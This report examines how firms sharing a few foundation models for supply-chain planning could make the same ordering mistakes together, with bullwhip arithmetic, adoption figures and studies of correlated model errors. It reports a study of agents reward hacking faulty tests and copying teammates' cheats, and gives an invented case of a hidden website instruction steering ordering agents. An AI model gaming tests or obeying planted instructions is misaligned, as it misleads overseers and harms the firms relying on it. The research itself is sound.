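# Correlated failures when many firms run supply chains on the same foundation models

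## How foundation models are used in supply-chain planning

A supply chain is the series of firms, such as farms, factories, warehouses, carriers and shops, that turns raw materials into a product on a shelf. Planning one means repeatedly deciding how much to make, buy, hold and move before knowing how much customers will want. Firms have begun to use foundation models for parts of this work. These are large models that a developer trains on broad data and that many firms then reuse for many tasks. The main kind is the large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini.

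Few companies supply foundation models. If rival grocers, chemical producers and hauliers all rely on the same one, a flaw in it could lead them to make the same mistake at the same time, and their suppliers would face a surge or collapse in orders unrelated to customer demand. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) warned that organisations with similar data and optimisation logic could amplify demand for the same suppliers, transport capacity or stock. The article gives no measurements to support this warning. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, a large vendor of planning software, so the concern extends beyond the industry's critics.

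### One crate of milk

Getting bottled milk onto a supermarket shelf involves six planning decisions. The shop forecasts demand, sets a safety stock (extra milk held in case forecasts or deliveries are wrong), and works out an order. Its buyers choose a supplier, perhaps comparing dairies on price and reliability. The dairy schedules production on its filling line, for which it needs bottles, and the bottle maker needs plastic resin from a chemical plant. A transport planner then picks the lorry and the route. An error in the forecast can affect every later decision.

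Many shops order by a simple rule, the order-up-to policy: each day, order whatever brings stock on hand and on order back to a target. The target has to last through the lead time, which is the wait between an order and its delivery, plus the day until the next chance to order:

target = daily forecast × (lead time in days + 1) + safety stock

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop expects to sell 100 crates a day and waits two days for deliveries. Its daily forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 crates. If errors on different days are unrelated, the standard deviation over three days is 10 × √3, or about 17 crates. Covering 95% of cases takes about 1.65 times that, or 29 crates. Rounding this safety stock up to 30 gives a target of 330 crates. As long as the forecast stays at 100, the shop reorders what it sold.

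Suppose the shop treats each day's sales as its new forecast, and on day 2 it sells 110 crates. The target rises by three days' worth of the change, from 330 to 360, so the shop orders the 110 crates it sold and 30 more. The dairy orders bottles by the same rule with the same lead time, so it reacts in the same way when its own demand jumps from 100 to 140.

| Day | Crates customers buy | Crates the shop orders | Crates' worth of bottles the dairy orders |
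|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 140 | 260 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A 10% rise in sales on one day has become a 160% rise in bottle orders, followed by a day with none because the rule gives the dairy a negative order on day 3. Planners call this growth in order swings from the shop to the factory the bullwhip effect. Batch ordering, price promotions and over-ordering during shortages also contribute to it. Forecasts that react more slowly to new sales reduce it. If the shop had averaged its last 30 days of sales, it would have ordered 111 crates on day 2 instead of 140.

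The swing can begin without any change in sales. If a program detects a storm warning and raises the forecast from 100 to 110, the target still rises by 30 crates and the dairy gets a sudden increase in orders. If fifty shops make the same adjustment on the same morning, the dairy receives orders for 1,500 extra crates.

### Where a foundation model comes in

Statistical forecasting engines, ordering rules and optimisation software have handled this arithmetic for decades without foundation models. Optimisation software takes a goal, such as the lowest transport cost, and constraints, such as line capacity and drivers' hours, and searches for the best plan that satisfies them. Companies still use this older software for much of their planning. Computer Weekly's *SAP introduces Autonomous Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes SAP's approach as embedding AI in the systems that already run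 planning, manufacturing and logistics. Duncan Angove of Blue Yonder, another planning software company, told SiliconANGLE in July 2025 that one reason for caution was that supply chains need precise decisions and generative AI had a record of hallucinating. Models have improved a good deal since then.

Planners have long read news reports, weather warnings and suppliers' emails and then changed forecasts by hand. A language model can read the same material and propose the changes. Kinaxis, a Canadian planning software company, reports that customers are setting up agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out several steps towards a goal. These agents are meant to analyse forecast quality and demand signals across business units and recommend better forecasting methods.

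An ordering agent is a model that decides how much a firm orders and when, with or without human approval. Some announced products come close. SAP (2026) gave rerouting supplier orders mid-shipment as an example of what Claude would do inside its software. The Letter Two's *SAP Recasts Joule as an Agentic AI Platform Driving Workflow Automation* (2025) describes an SAP agent that runs the checks a factory needs before it starts a production order, suggests workarounds, and can release the order itself. Language models can also negotiate price and delivery dates with suppliers, and researchers have tested in simulations how they behave when they set order quantities.

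Coding models can also shape supply-chain planning by writing a firm's planning software. The finished program runs without the model, so a count of agents would miss it, and a mistaken assumption in the program can survive long after the firm has changed model providers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32% of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed in May and June 2026 worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it with coding agents. That figure covers all kinds of software, not just planning software.

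Developers train time-series foundation models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, on large collections of historical time series so that the models can forecast sales of a product they haven't seen without separate training. Such a model replaces the statistical forecasting engine, whereas a language model usually adjusts that engine's output.

Surveys of "AI forecasting" blur these differences. The research firm Gartner (2025) expects 70% of large organisations to adopt AI-based forecasting by 2030, but it uses the term to mean machine learning in place of traditional statistical engines. A dairy that trains a small machine-learning model on its own sales would count, even though it would share no foundation model with other firms.

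### Five layers that firms may share

Two firms can have something in common at five levels:

- the model itself, meaning the same version with the same trained parameters;
- the model family, meaning models that a provider built from the same base or by the same training process;
- the planning software vendor, whose forecasting methods, default settings and standing instructions to the model reach many customers;
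- the cloud or gateway, meaning the data centres where a model runs or the service that passes requests to it;
- the input data, such as a weather forecast, a price feed or a news report.

A dairy may plan with SAP's software and its bottle maker with Oracle's, but both may still send their questions to the same foundation model. SAP (2026) offers models from Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through its generative AI hub. Oracle (2025) supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta and xAI in the tool its customers use to build agents. Kinaxis names OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, so all three vendors list models from OpenAI and Google.

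Customers may mostly use the same model even when a vendor offers many. In May 2026 SAP announced that Claude would become "a primary reasoning and agentic capability" across its AI products, while it continued to support other models. If most customers accept the vendor's choice, one such decision could move many firms onto one model family. Oracle's help page *Which large language models (LLMs) are currently used or supported* gives Cohere, Meta and OpenAI as examples of the providers behind its AI features, a narrower set than its agent-building tool allows. These sources do not include the share of customers' requests that goes to each model.

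Chris Burchett, Blue Yonder's head of generative AI, said in an interview sponsored by the company that it had selected Nvidia's Nemotron models for the small tasks that agents repeat constantly, and that the most advanced outside models remained key to its success (SiliconANGLE, *Blue Yonder pushes supply chain AI toward autonomous operations*, 2026). Nemotron is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and adapt them. Burchett also said that no running copy of a model serves more than one customer. This protects customers' data but adds no diversity, since separate copies of the same model have the same weaknesses.

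Users rarely see the gateway. ERP Today's *SAP and Anthropic Integrate Claude with SAP Joule Using Model Context Protocol* explains how Joule, SAP's assistant, adds business context to a user's request and then passes it through the hub to a language model. A fault in such a hub could cut customers off from several providers at once. The layer beneath the gateway is the cloud. Blue Yonder builds agents with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and runs its models on Azure. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly three-quarters of the global cloud market. They also note that only a handful of firms produce the more than 300 existing foundation models.

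The main risk of sharing a cloud service is an outage that stops many firms at once, which everyone notices. But firms that share a model or a data feed can all make mistakes while their systems appear to be working.

### How far adoption has gone

General figures for AI use are weak evidence about its use in planning. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three such figures. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function. Of the US businesses on Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a representative US Census Bureau survey that ended in May, 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. These figures cover different populations and measure different things, so an average of them would be meaningless.

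The figures for supply chains are much smaller. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 5% of respondents were scaling AI agents in supply chain or inventory management. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which breaks down the survey's results by function, reports 9% for service operations. The survey defined agents as systems based on foundation models, so it is more relevant here than most. Gartner (2026) estimated that 5% of enterprises using supply-chain software had adopted agentic features in 2025, and predicted 60% by 2030. The two 5% figures measure different things a year apart, so their agreement is partly coincidence.

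Companies' investment in AI for supply chains is ahead of their use of it. *Chief supply chain officers unclear on AI investment returns* (Davison, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which AI accounted for 67% of digital investment in supply chains, while 55% of the executives in charge were unclear about the returns.

*Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that by 2030 only 5% of the organisations automating their planning will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. This is consistent with the forecast of 60% adoption, because a firm can buy an agent and still have a planner approve everything it proposes. Gartner's analysts see the most scope for automation in routine work such as replenishment, and the least in designing the network or setting inventory policy. Replenishment is where the bullwhip effect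 arises, so low overall autonomy is less reassuring than it sounds.

The vendors, which are all selling to cautious buyers, stress human control. SAP says that Claude's actions are subject to the same approvals and policies as employees' decisions, and Kinaxis promises "human-in-the-loop oversight". Burchett said that agents that work together across a whole supply chain exist in Blue Yonder's labs but in few customer deployments.

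Spending records offer a more independent check. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) examined business use of tokens, the units of text that providers use to meter usage. Agents working around the clock would spread token use across the week. But Sunday's share of business token use on Ramp fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card purchases. Stevens concluded that employees start and supervise most AI use. This is weak evidence about supply-chain planning, because software engineers dominate the data and a supermarket's overnight orders would barely affect the totals.

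Meanwhile, the number of supervisors is falling. *AI drives supply chain headcount down* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner figures showing that nearly half of supply chains have cut staff over the past two years, by 10.5% on average and mainly because of AI. Two-thirds of leaders said the cuts fell mostly on entry-level posts. If junior planners check routine orders, firms may keep the approval step but give each order less attention.

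There are few named deployments in the three sectors that matter most here. In food retail, *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (Garland, 2026) reports that Walmart uses technology to decide how to reroute or position stock before severe weather. *Walmart bets on AI and digital twins to shape its supply chain* (Gross, 2026) also describes the company's use of digital twins, computer replicas of a physical operation. Older optimisation software can do both jobs, so these cases do not establish that a foundation model makes the decisions. The clearest named user of planning agents is Jabil, an electronics manufacturer. Its planning director told Inside Logistics that the agents speed up decisions, with human safeguards (*Kinaxis launches Maestro Agents to advance AI-driven supply chain decision making*).

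For chemicals and freight, the evidence is mostly that vendors offer products. Oracle (2026) announced agents for planning, procurement, manufacturing, maintenance and logistics, and Blue Yonder sells a logistics agent. SAP and Anthropic plan custom agents for several industries, but their examples (the public sector, healthcare, education, life sciences and utilities) don't include food, chemicals or freight. McKinsey's breakdown doesn't list food or chemicals separately, and only 61 of its respondents work in travel and logistics.

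### Whose models firms pay for

Estimates of providers' market shares disagree, partly because some measure use and others measure spending. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic at 32% of large-company LLM use in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20% and Meta at 9%. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Dataconomy's *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* (2025). A later survey of 100 chief information officers by a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI at 56% of spending on models and found that 44% of companies used Anthropic's, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

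The most recent figures come from payments data. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI: 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. These overlapping shares imply that at least 28.6% of businesses, half of those that paid for AI, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Almost four in five paying firms were Anthropic customers. Two paying firms picked at random are therefore likely to share a provider, and many also have a second provider to turn to.

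Yet a payment does not show which model, if any, sets a firm's orders. Kharazian attributes 72% of the spending that Ramp can classify by department to engineering teams. A grocer that uses Claude through SAP's software may pay SAP and never appear among Anthropic's customers. None of these surveys separates planning from other work. The concentration of the market for models is well documented, but nobody appears to have counted how many food, chemical or logistics firms leave ordering decisions to each provider's models.

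### The argument in five premises

No known study tests competing firms that share both a model and a supplier. The case for concern has to be put together from separate pieces of evidence, and it needs five premises:

1. Many firms plan with the same few foundation models.
2. Firms that share a model tend to make the same errors at the same time.
3. Errors that firms make together do not cancel out when their orders reach a common supplier, and the bullwhip effect may enlarge them.
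4. Stocks and substitute products or suppliers are too small, or too slow, to absorb the result.
5. Rules that require diversity among models, or closer oversight of their use, would reduce the harm.

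## What a correlated failure is and how to measure it

Two grocers that share a model will sometimes get an order badly wrong on the same day, but so will two grocers with nothing in common. Their failures are correlated if they coincide more often than they would if each firm erred independently. Suppose each grocer fails on 10% of days. If their errors are unrelated, both will fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of days. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It works equally well for firms, and if both fail at the same rate p it reduces to:

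chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The error correlation, ρ (rho), runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.5, the grocers fail together on 5.5% of days. Halving each grocer's failure rate to 5% would cut this to 2.6% with the correlation unchanged.

A high correlation does not prove that a shared model caused the failures, because some days are hard for everyone to forecast. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models made judgements about their teammates in the card game Hanabi. Copies of one model failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but most of the association arose because some judgements were harder than others. A fair test would compare firms that share a model with firms that don't, on the same days.

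### Four reasons why firms act alike

Suppose twenty supermarket chains double their orders of bottled water in the same week. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | All twenty use a model that misread a weather warning | Models that read the warning differently |
| Cascade | One chain's huge order emptied the bottler's warehouse, and the others ordered extra after short deliveries | More stock at the bottler |
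| Imitation | Buyers saw one chain stocking up and copied it | No sight of other chains' orders |
| Correct agreement | A heatwave is coming and customers will want the water | Nothing, because the orders are right |

Reliability engineers have long studied failures that share a cause. *Common cause failures*, a chapter in a University of Idaho textbook, lists vibration, temperature and miscalibration as typical causes that undermine redundancy. A spare pump is little use if the same heat stops both pumps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of such events at nuclear plants. They also count hidden deficiencies that would have made components fail if the plant had needed them. An ordering agent could have a hidden fault for months, such as ordering badly during heatwaves, that nobody notices until summer.

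A common cause can also start a cascade. If fifty shops misread the same storm warning, their shared error is a common cause, and the resulting surge in the dairy's bottle orders is a cascade. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model the two separately because they need different remedies. Cutting links between agents limits how far a failure spreads but does not fix a fault in the model they all share. This result comes from a mathematical model with illustrative numbers, not from measurements.

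An analyst who looks only at orders can easily mistake correct agreement for a correlated failure. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulate a financial market and split each trade into a response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. They then measure how far the remainders move together. For a shop, the equivalent of the remainder is the difference between what it ordered and what it turned out to need. This is hard to measure because a shop that sold out doesn't know how much more it could have sold. Correct orders can also empty a supplier's warehouse, but using different models would not have prevented that.

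### Whether agents copy one another

The evidence on imitation is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four language models a task that 32 finance professionals in London had done in an earlier experiment. Each trader bought or sold an imaginary asset after seeing the previous trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the task, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. In those cases, the models tended to trade against the crowd.

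This independence was partly a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone and ignored the information in earlier trades. Their behaviour also changed with their instructions. In one version, Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable. That was true in 82% of decisions, and the models followed the crowd in 47%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

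Firms can act alike without knowing what the others have done. The traders in this experiment received separate signals, but supermarkets may feed the same weather forecast into the same model, and could then all place the same wrong order.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found much more copying. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only a cheat could pass it, and their instructions forbade cheating. Working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour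 cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall rate in these networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and the results depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The two tasks gave agents very different reasons to copy. Hansen and Lee's traders had useful information of their own. In Vaid's experiments, honest code always failed the faulty test, while the shared record contained code that passed. Something similar might happen within one firm during a shortage, if its agents could see that suppliers had filled only the inflated orders. Rival firms rarely see each other's records in such detail. Neither study tested supply chains, so we don't know how much ordering agents would imitate each other.

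### When the shared model is unavailable, wrong or manipulated

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents built on the same foundation model may share its failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. It matters to a supplier whether the model has stopped working, made a mistake or come under someone else's influence. The three supply-chain cases below are invented.

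Firms that share a model can fail together when it becomes **unavailable**. Suppose forty grocers use agents that send their milk orders to a dairy at five each morning, and one day the model provider's service is down until noon. The dairy receives almost no orders, cuts production, and gets two days' worth of orders the next morning. A grocer with a simple fallback, such as repeating last week's order, can limit the damage.

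Firms that rely on the same model can all act on the same wrong output. For example, a port tells chemical distributors that it will be closed until 04/03, meaning 4 March. The model reads the date as 3 April, and every distributor that relies on it orders an extra month's supply of solvent. They may not notice the mistake until the supplier runs out.

Hansen and Lee found a real example of a similar mistake. When they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though its instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the reversed colours. A model update can therefore remove an error from many firms at once, but it could also introduce one.

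Manipulation can cause a correlated failure. For example, a haulier hides an instruction on its website for any model that reads the page to rate the company as the most reliable. AI agents at several food producers send it their loads in the same week, and lorries queue outside its depot.

An attacker can choose the worst moment, such as the week before Christmas, so the past frequency of accidents is a poor guide to the risk of an attack. Nagaraj and Lee also point out that a widely shared model is an attractive target if the attacker's gain grows with the number of users but the cost does not. In a market simulation, Ross and colleagues tested an attack that required access only to the models' input. They gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which said that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value. When all the traders were language models, the price deviated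 from the true value by five to seven times as much as it did with traders who bought and sold at random.

### The risk floor

Small independent errors in customers' orders cause a supplier little trouble, because some customers order too much while others order too little, and the errors offset each other. The errors cancel less when they are correlated across customers.

Suppose N distributors buy from one supplier. Each distributor's order differs from what it needs by an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of N individual variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ²:

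variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as more distributors join, because their separate errors cancel. The term ρσ², the risk floor, stays the same however many distributors there are. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, traces this result to portfolio theory, in which an investor who spreads money across many shares is still exposed to a fall in the whole market.

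Now suppose 20 distributors each need 100 units and order 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The supplier expects to sell 2,000 units. The spare stock in this table is calculated with the same multiplier of 1.65 as in the milk example, which covers 95% of cases if the errors are bell-shaped.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the total | Spare stock needed | Effective number of independent firms |
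|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 148 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 152 | 251 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 290 | 478 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 400 | 660 | 1 |

The effective number is how many fully independent firms would give an equally variable average:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This number cannot rise above 1/ρ, however many firms join. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent ones.

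Dividing the same volume among more, smaller customers barely helps either when their errors are correlated. If 1,000 distributors shared the same 2,000 units, with errors of the same relative size, the standard deviation of the total would fall from 89 to 13 at ρ = 0, but only from 290 to 283 at ρ = 0.5.

The floor also depends on σ, so a more accurate shared model can be safer than several poor ones. If the shared model halved each distributor's standard deviation to 10, the total's standard deviation would be 200 even at ρ = 1. Using models from different families removes only the part of the floor that comes from sharing a family.

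Correlation does not detect a shared error that stays constant. If a model made every distributor order exactly 5% too much every day, the errors would never vary, so there would be no correlation to measure, but the supplier would still ship 100 unwanted units a day. The supplier could learn to expect this excess, but the distributors would be left with the stock. Anyone auditing a shared model should therefore check the average error as well as the correlation.

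### Days when everyone fails

Two groups of firms can have the same failure rates and the same correlation but pose very different risks to their supplier. Here are two invented groups of three distributors over 100 days:

| Number of distributors that fail | Days in group A | Days in group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 82 |
| One | 18 | 6 |
| Two | 0 | 12 |
| All three | 4 | 0 |

In both groups, each distributor fails on 10 days and each pair fails together on four, so ρ is 0.33 for every pair. A supplier with enough reserves to cover two failures would run short on four days with group A but never with group B. The variance formula gives the same result for both groups because it uses only the correlations between pairs.

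A rare fault in a shared model produces this pattern on a larger scale. Suppose such a fault makes all 20 distributors in a group fail on 1% of days, and on the remaining days each has an independent 9% chance of failing. Chen's formula gives a correlation of only about 0.09 between any two distributors, even though all 20 fail together on one day in a hundred. If their failures were independent, this would practically never happen.

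Language models fail together more often than one would predict from their pairwise correlations. Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2% in estimates based on pairwise correlations. When Chen asked 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the answer options, all the models failed on the same ten questions. Choosing an order quantity is more like answering without options, although none of these tests involved orders.

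Researchers were measuring joint failure before firms had ordering agents. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues studied whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same people, and found that sharing training data appeared to increase this tendency. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups and colleagues found that, among commercial systems, a failure by the most accurate one was the strongest sign that all the others would fail too. Likewise, a bad order from a supplier's most reliable customer might be a stronger sign that other customers' orders are wrong than a bad order from one that often makes mistakes.

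Joint failures are rare, so counting them directly takes a lot of data. Chen's 5.2% is based on 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A supplier whose customers all fail together on 1% of days would see no such day in about one year out of twelve, assuming 250 working days a year. Testing the customers' models on the same invented crises would produce more failures to count, but only for the kinds of crisis the testers thought to include.

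## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two grocers that use the same model can easily make the same mistake. Grocers that use different models may also do this, because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. The more often this happens, the less firms gain from using different models. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and other tests with known answers, and little comes from forecasts.

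### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. Two good models will agree on right answers, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

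| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree more often on HELM, whose questions have three wrong options each, than on Hugging Face, where most have nine. When both models were wrong, every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than the random rate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a firm that bought both for diversity would have gained almost none. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

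Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to rating suppliers. They rated 450 of the pairings themselves and measured how far each model's ratings deviated from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these deviations had a correlation of about 0.65.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each option. It too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

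### What makes two models alike

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement when the other features stay the same. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

Agreement on errors also rose with accuracy, by 5 percentage points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. For HELM, the regression predicts that two such models from rival companies will give the same answer on 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 62% for two average models from the same company. A firm that replaces one leading model with another may get less diversity than the change of provider suggests.

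These features explained between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs, so knowing them still leaves much of the similarity between two models unexplained. Chen compared 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also found that sharing a provider made little difference. On a mixture of questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

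Even a clear fall in error correlation may prevent few joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues judged claims as true or false by reading the internal activity of pairs of models. With one method, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If the model from another family is less accurate, its additional errors can cancel out the benefit of a lower correlation.

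In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict whether two models will make the same mistakes than checking whether they share a provider. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. Two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than separately. They adjusted the compression results for the texts' length and mix of characters, then used them to measure how differently two models write.

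On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. A buyer could calculate the measure from the models' answers alone.

### How much agreement to expect

Kim and colleagues calculate their random rate as if models were equally likely to choose any wrong option. They acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that some questions are harder. Both differences would make unrelated models agree more often than the random rate.

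A null model is a statement of how much agreement to expect if the models have nothing in common beyond what the analyst has chosen to allow for. Return to the two imaginary grocers that each fail on 10% of days, and would both fail on 1% if every day were equally hard to forecast. Now suppose that they each fail on 5% of ordinary days but on 30% of holidays and other unusual days, which make up a fifth of the year. Each still fails on 10% of days overall, but both now fail on 2%:

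0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.02

The grocers share no model and don't affect each other, but their failures still have a correlation of 0.11. An analyst whose null model ignored unusual days would find twice as many joint failures as expected.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for such differences with item response theory, a method developed for analysing exams. Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study with Kim. The method estimates an ability for each model and two numbers for each question: its difficulty, and its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With the sign arranged so that a larger number means a harder question, the formula is:

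chance of a right answer = Φ(discrimination × ability − difficulty)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. If discrimination is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has an 84% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 16% chance for a question of difficulty 2. The null model assumes that, given ability, difficulty and discrimination, each model's success is independent of the others'. The researchers subtracted the predicted chances from the actual results and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated, much as Ross and colleagues did with trades.

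They applied this method to data from the same two leaderboards. When they assumed every question was equally difficult, the models' errors were strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On this reading, many models failed together because the questions were hard.

But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own failures. If every model shares a weakness, the method treats the questions it affects as hard and detects no remaining correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

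The researchers found the same effect with models they had trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty models of one type, random forests, looked independent until the researchers added models of other types. Similarity between models can therefore go undetected when all the models in a group are very similar.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide in advance which causes of agreement to allow for. For HELM, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or all so similar that the test could not detect it. The results were clearer for Hugging Face's wider range of models, which fell into clusters that matched their contributors, families and development methods better than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Some of the shared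 error therefore seems to come from the models' origins.

Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement for each pair of models, question by question, from the wrong answers of the other 36 models. After accounting for this, pairs that wrote more differently still shared fewer errors, so difficult questions and tempting wrong options don't fully explain why some pairs share more errors than others.

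### When the answer is a quantity

A model can order too much or too little. The difficulty of an ordering problem can explain why several models make large errors, but not necessarily why they all order too much.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. All the models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. After the researchers removed this trend, the average errors of two different models on the same questions still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

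The study also compared errors on the same questions. Single answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, and using different models lowered it by about a third, to 0.59. By the formula for the effective number, thirty firms that shared a model would be worth 1.1 independent firms, and thirty firms with different models would be worth about 1.7.

The cause is unknown. The models may have learned the same mistaken facts, or the wording of some questions may have misled them all. Errors in the official answers would also look like shared mistakes, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference.

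Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question. The researchers also let copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own. This reduced the spread of the answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. A planner who sees five copies of an agent settle on the same order quantity therefore has little extra reason to trust that quantity.

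### Forecasts of events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the published test of rival language models closest to demand forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77.

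With that average, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's upper limit, 1/ρ.

Spiro ran the models in 2025 on questions settled between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. He marked 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so the likely leaks did not produce the result. The check could still miss questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen.

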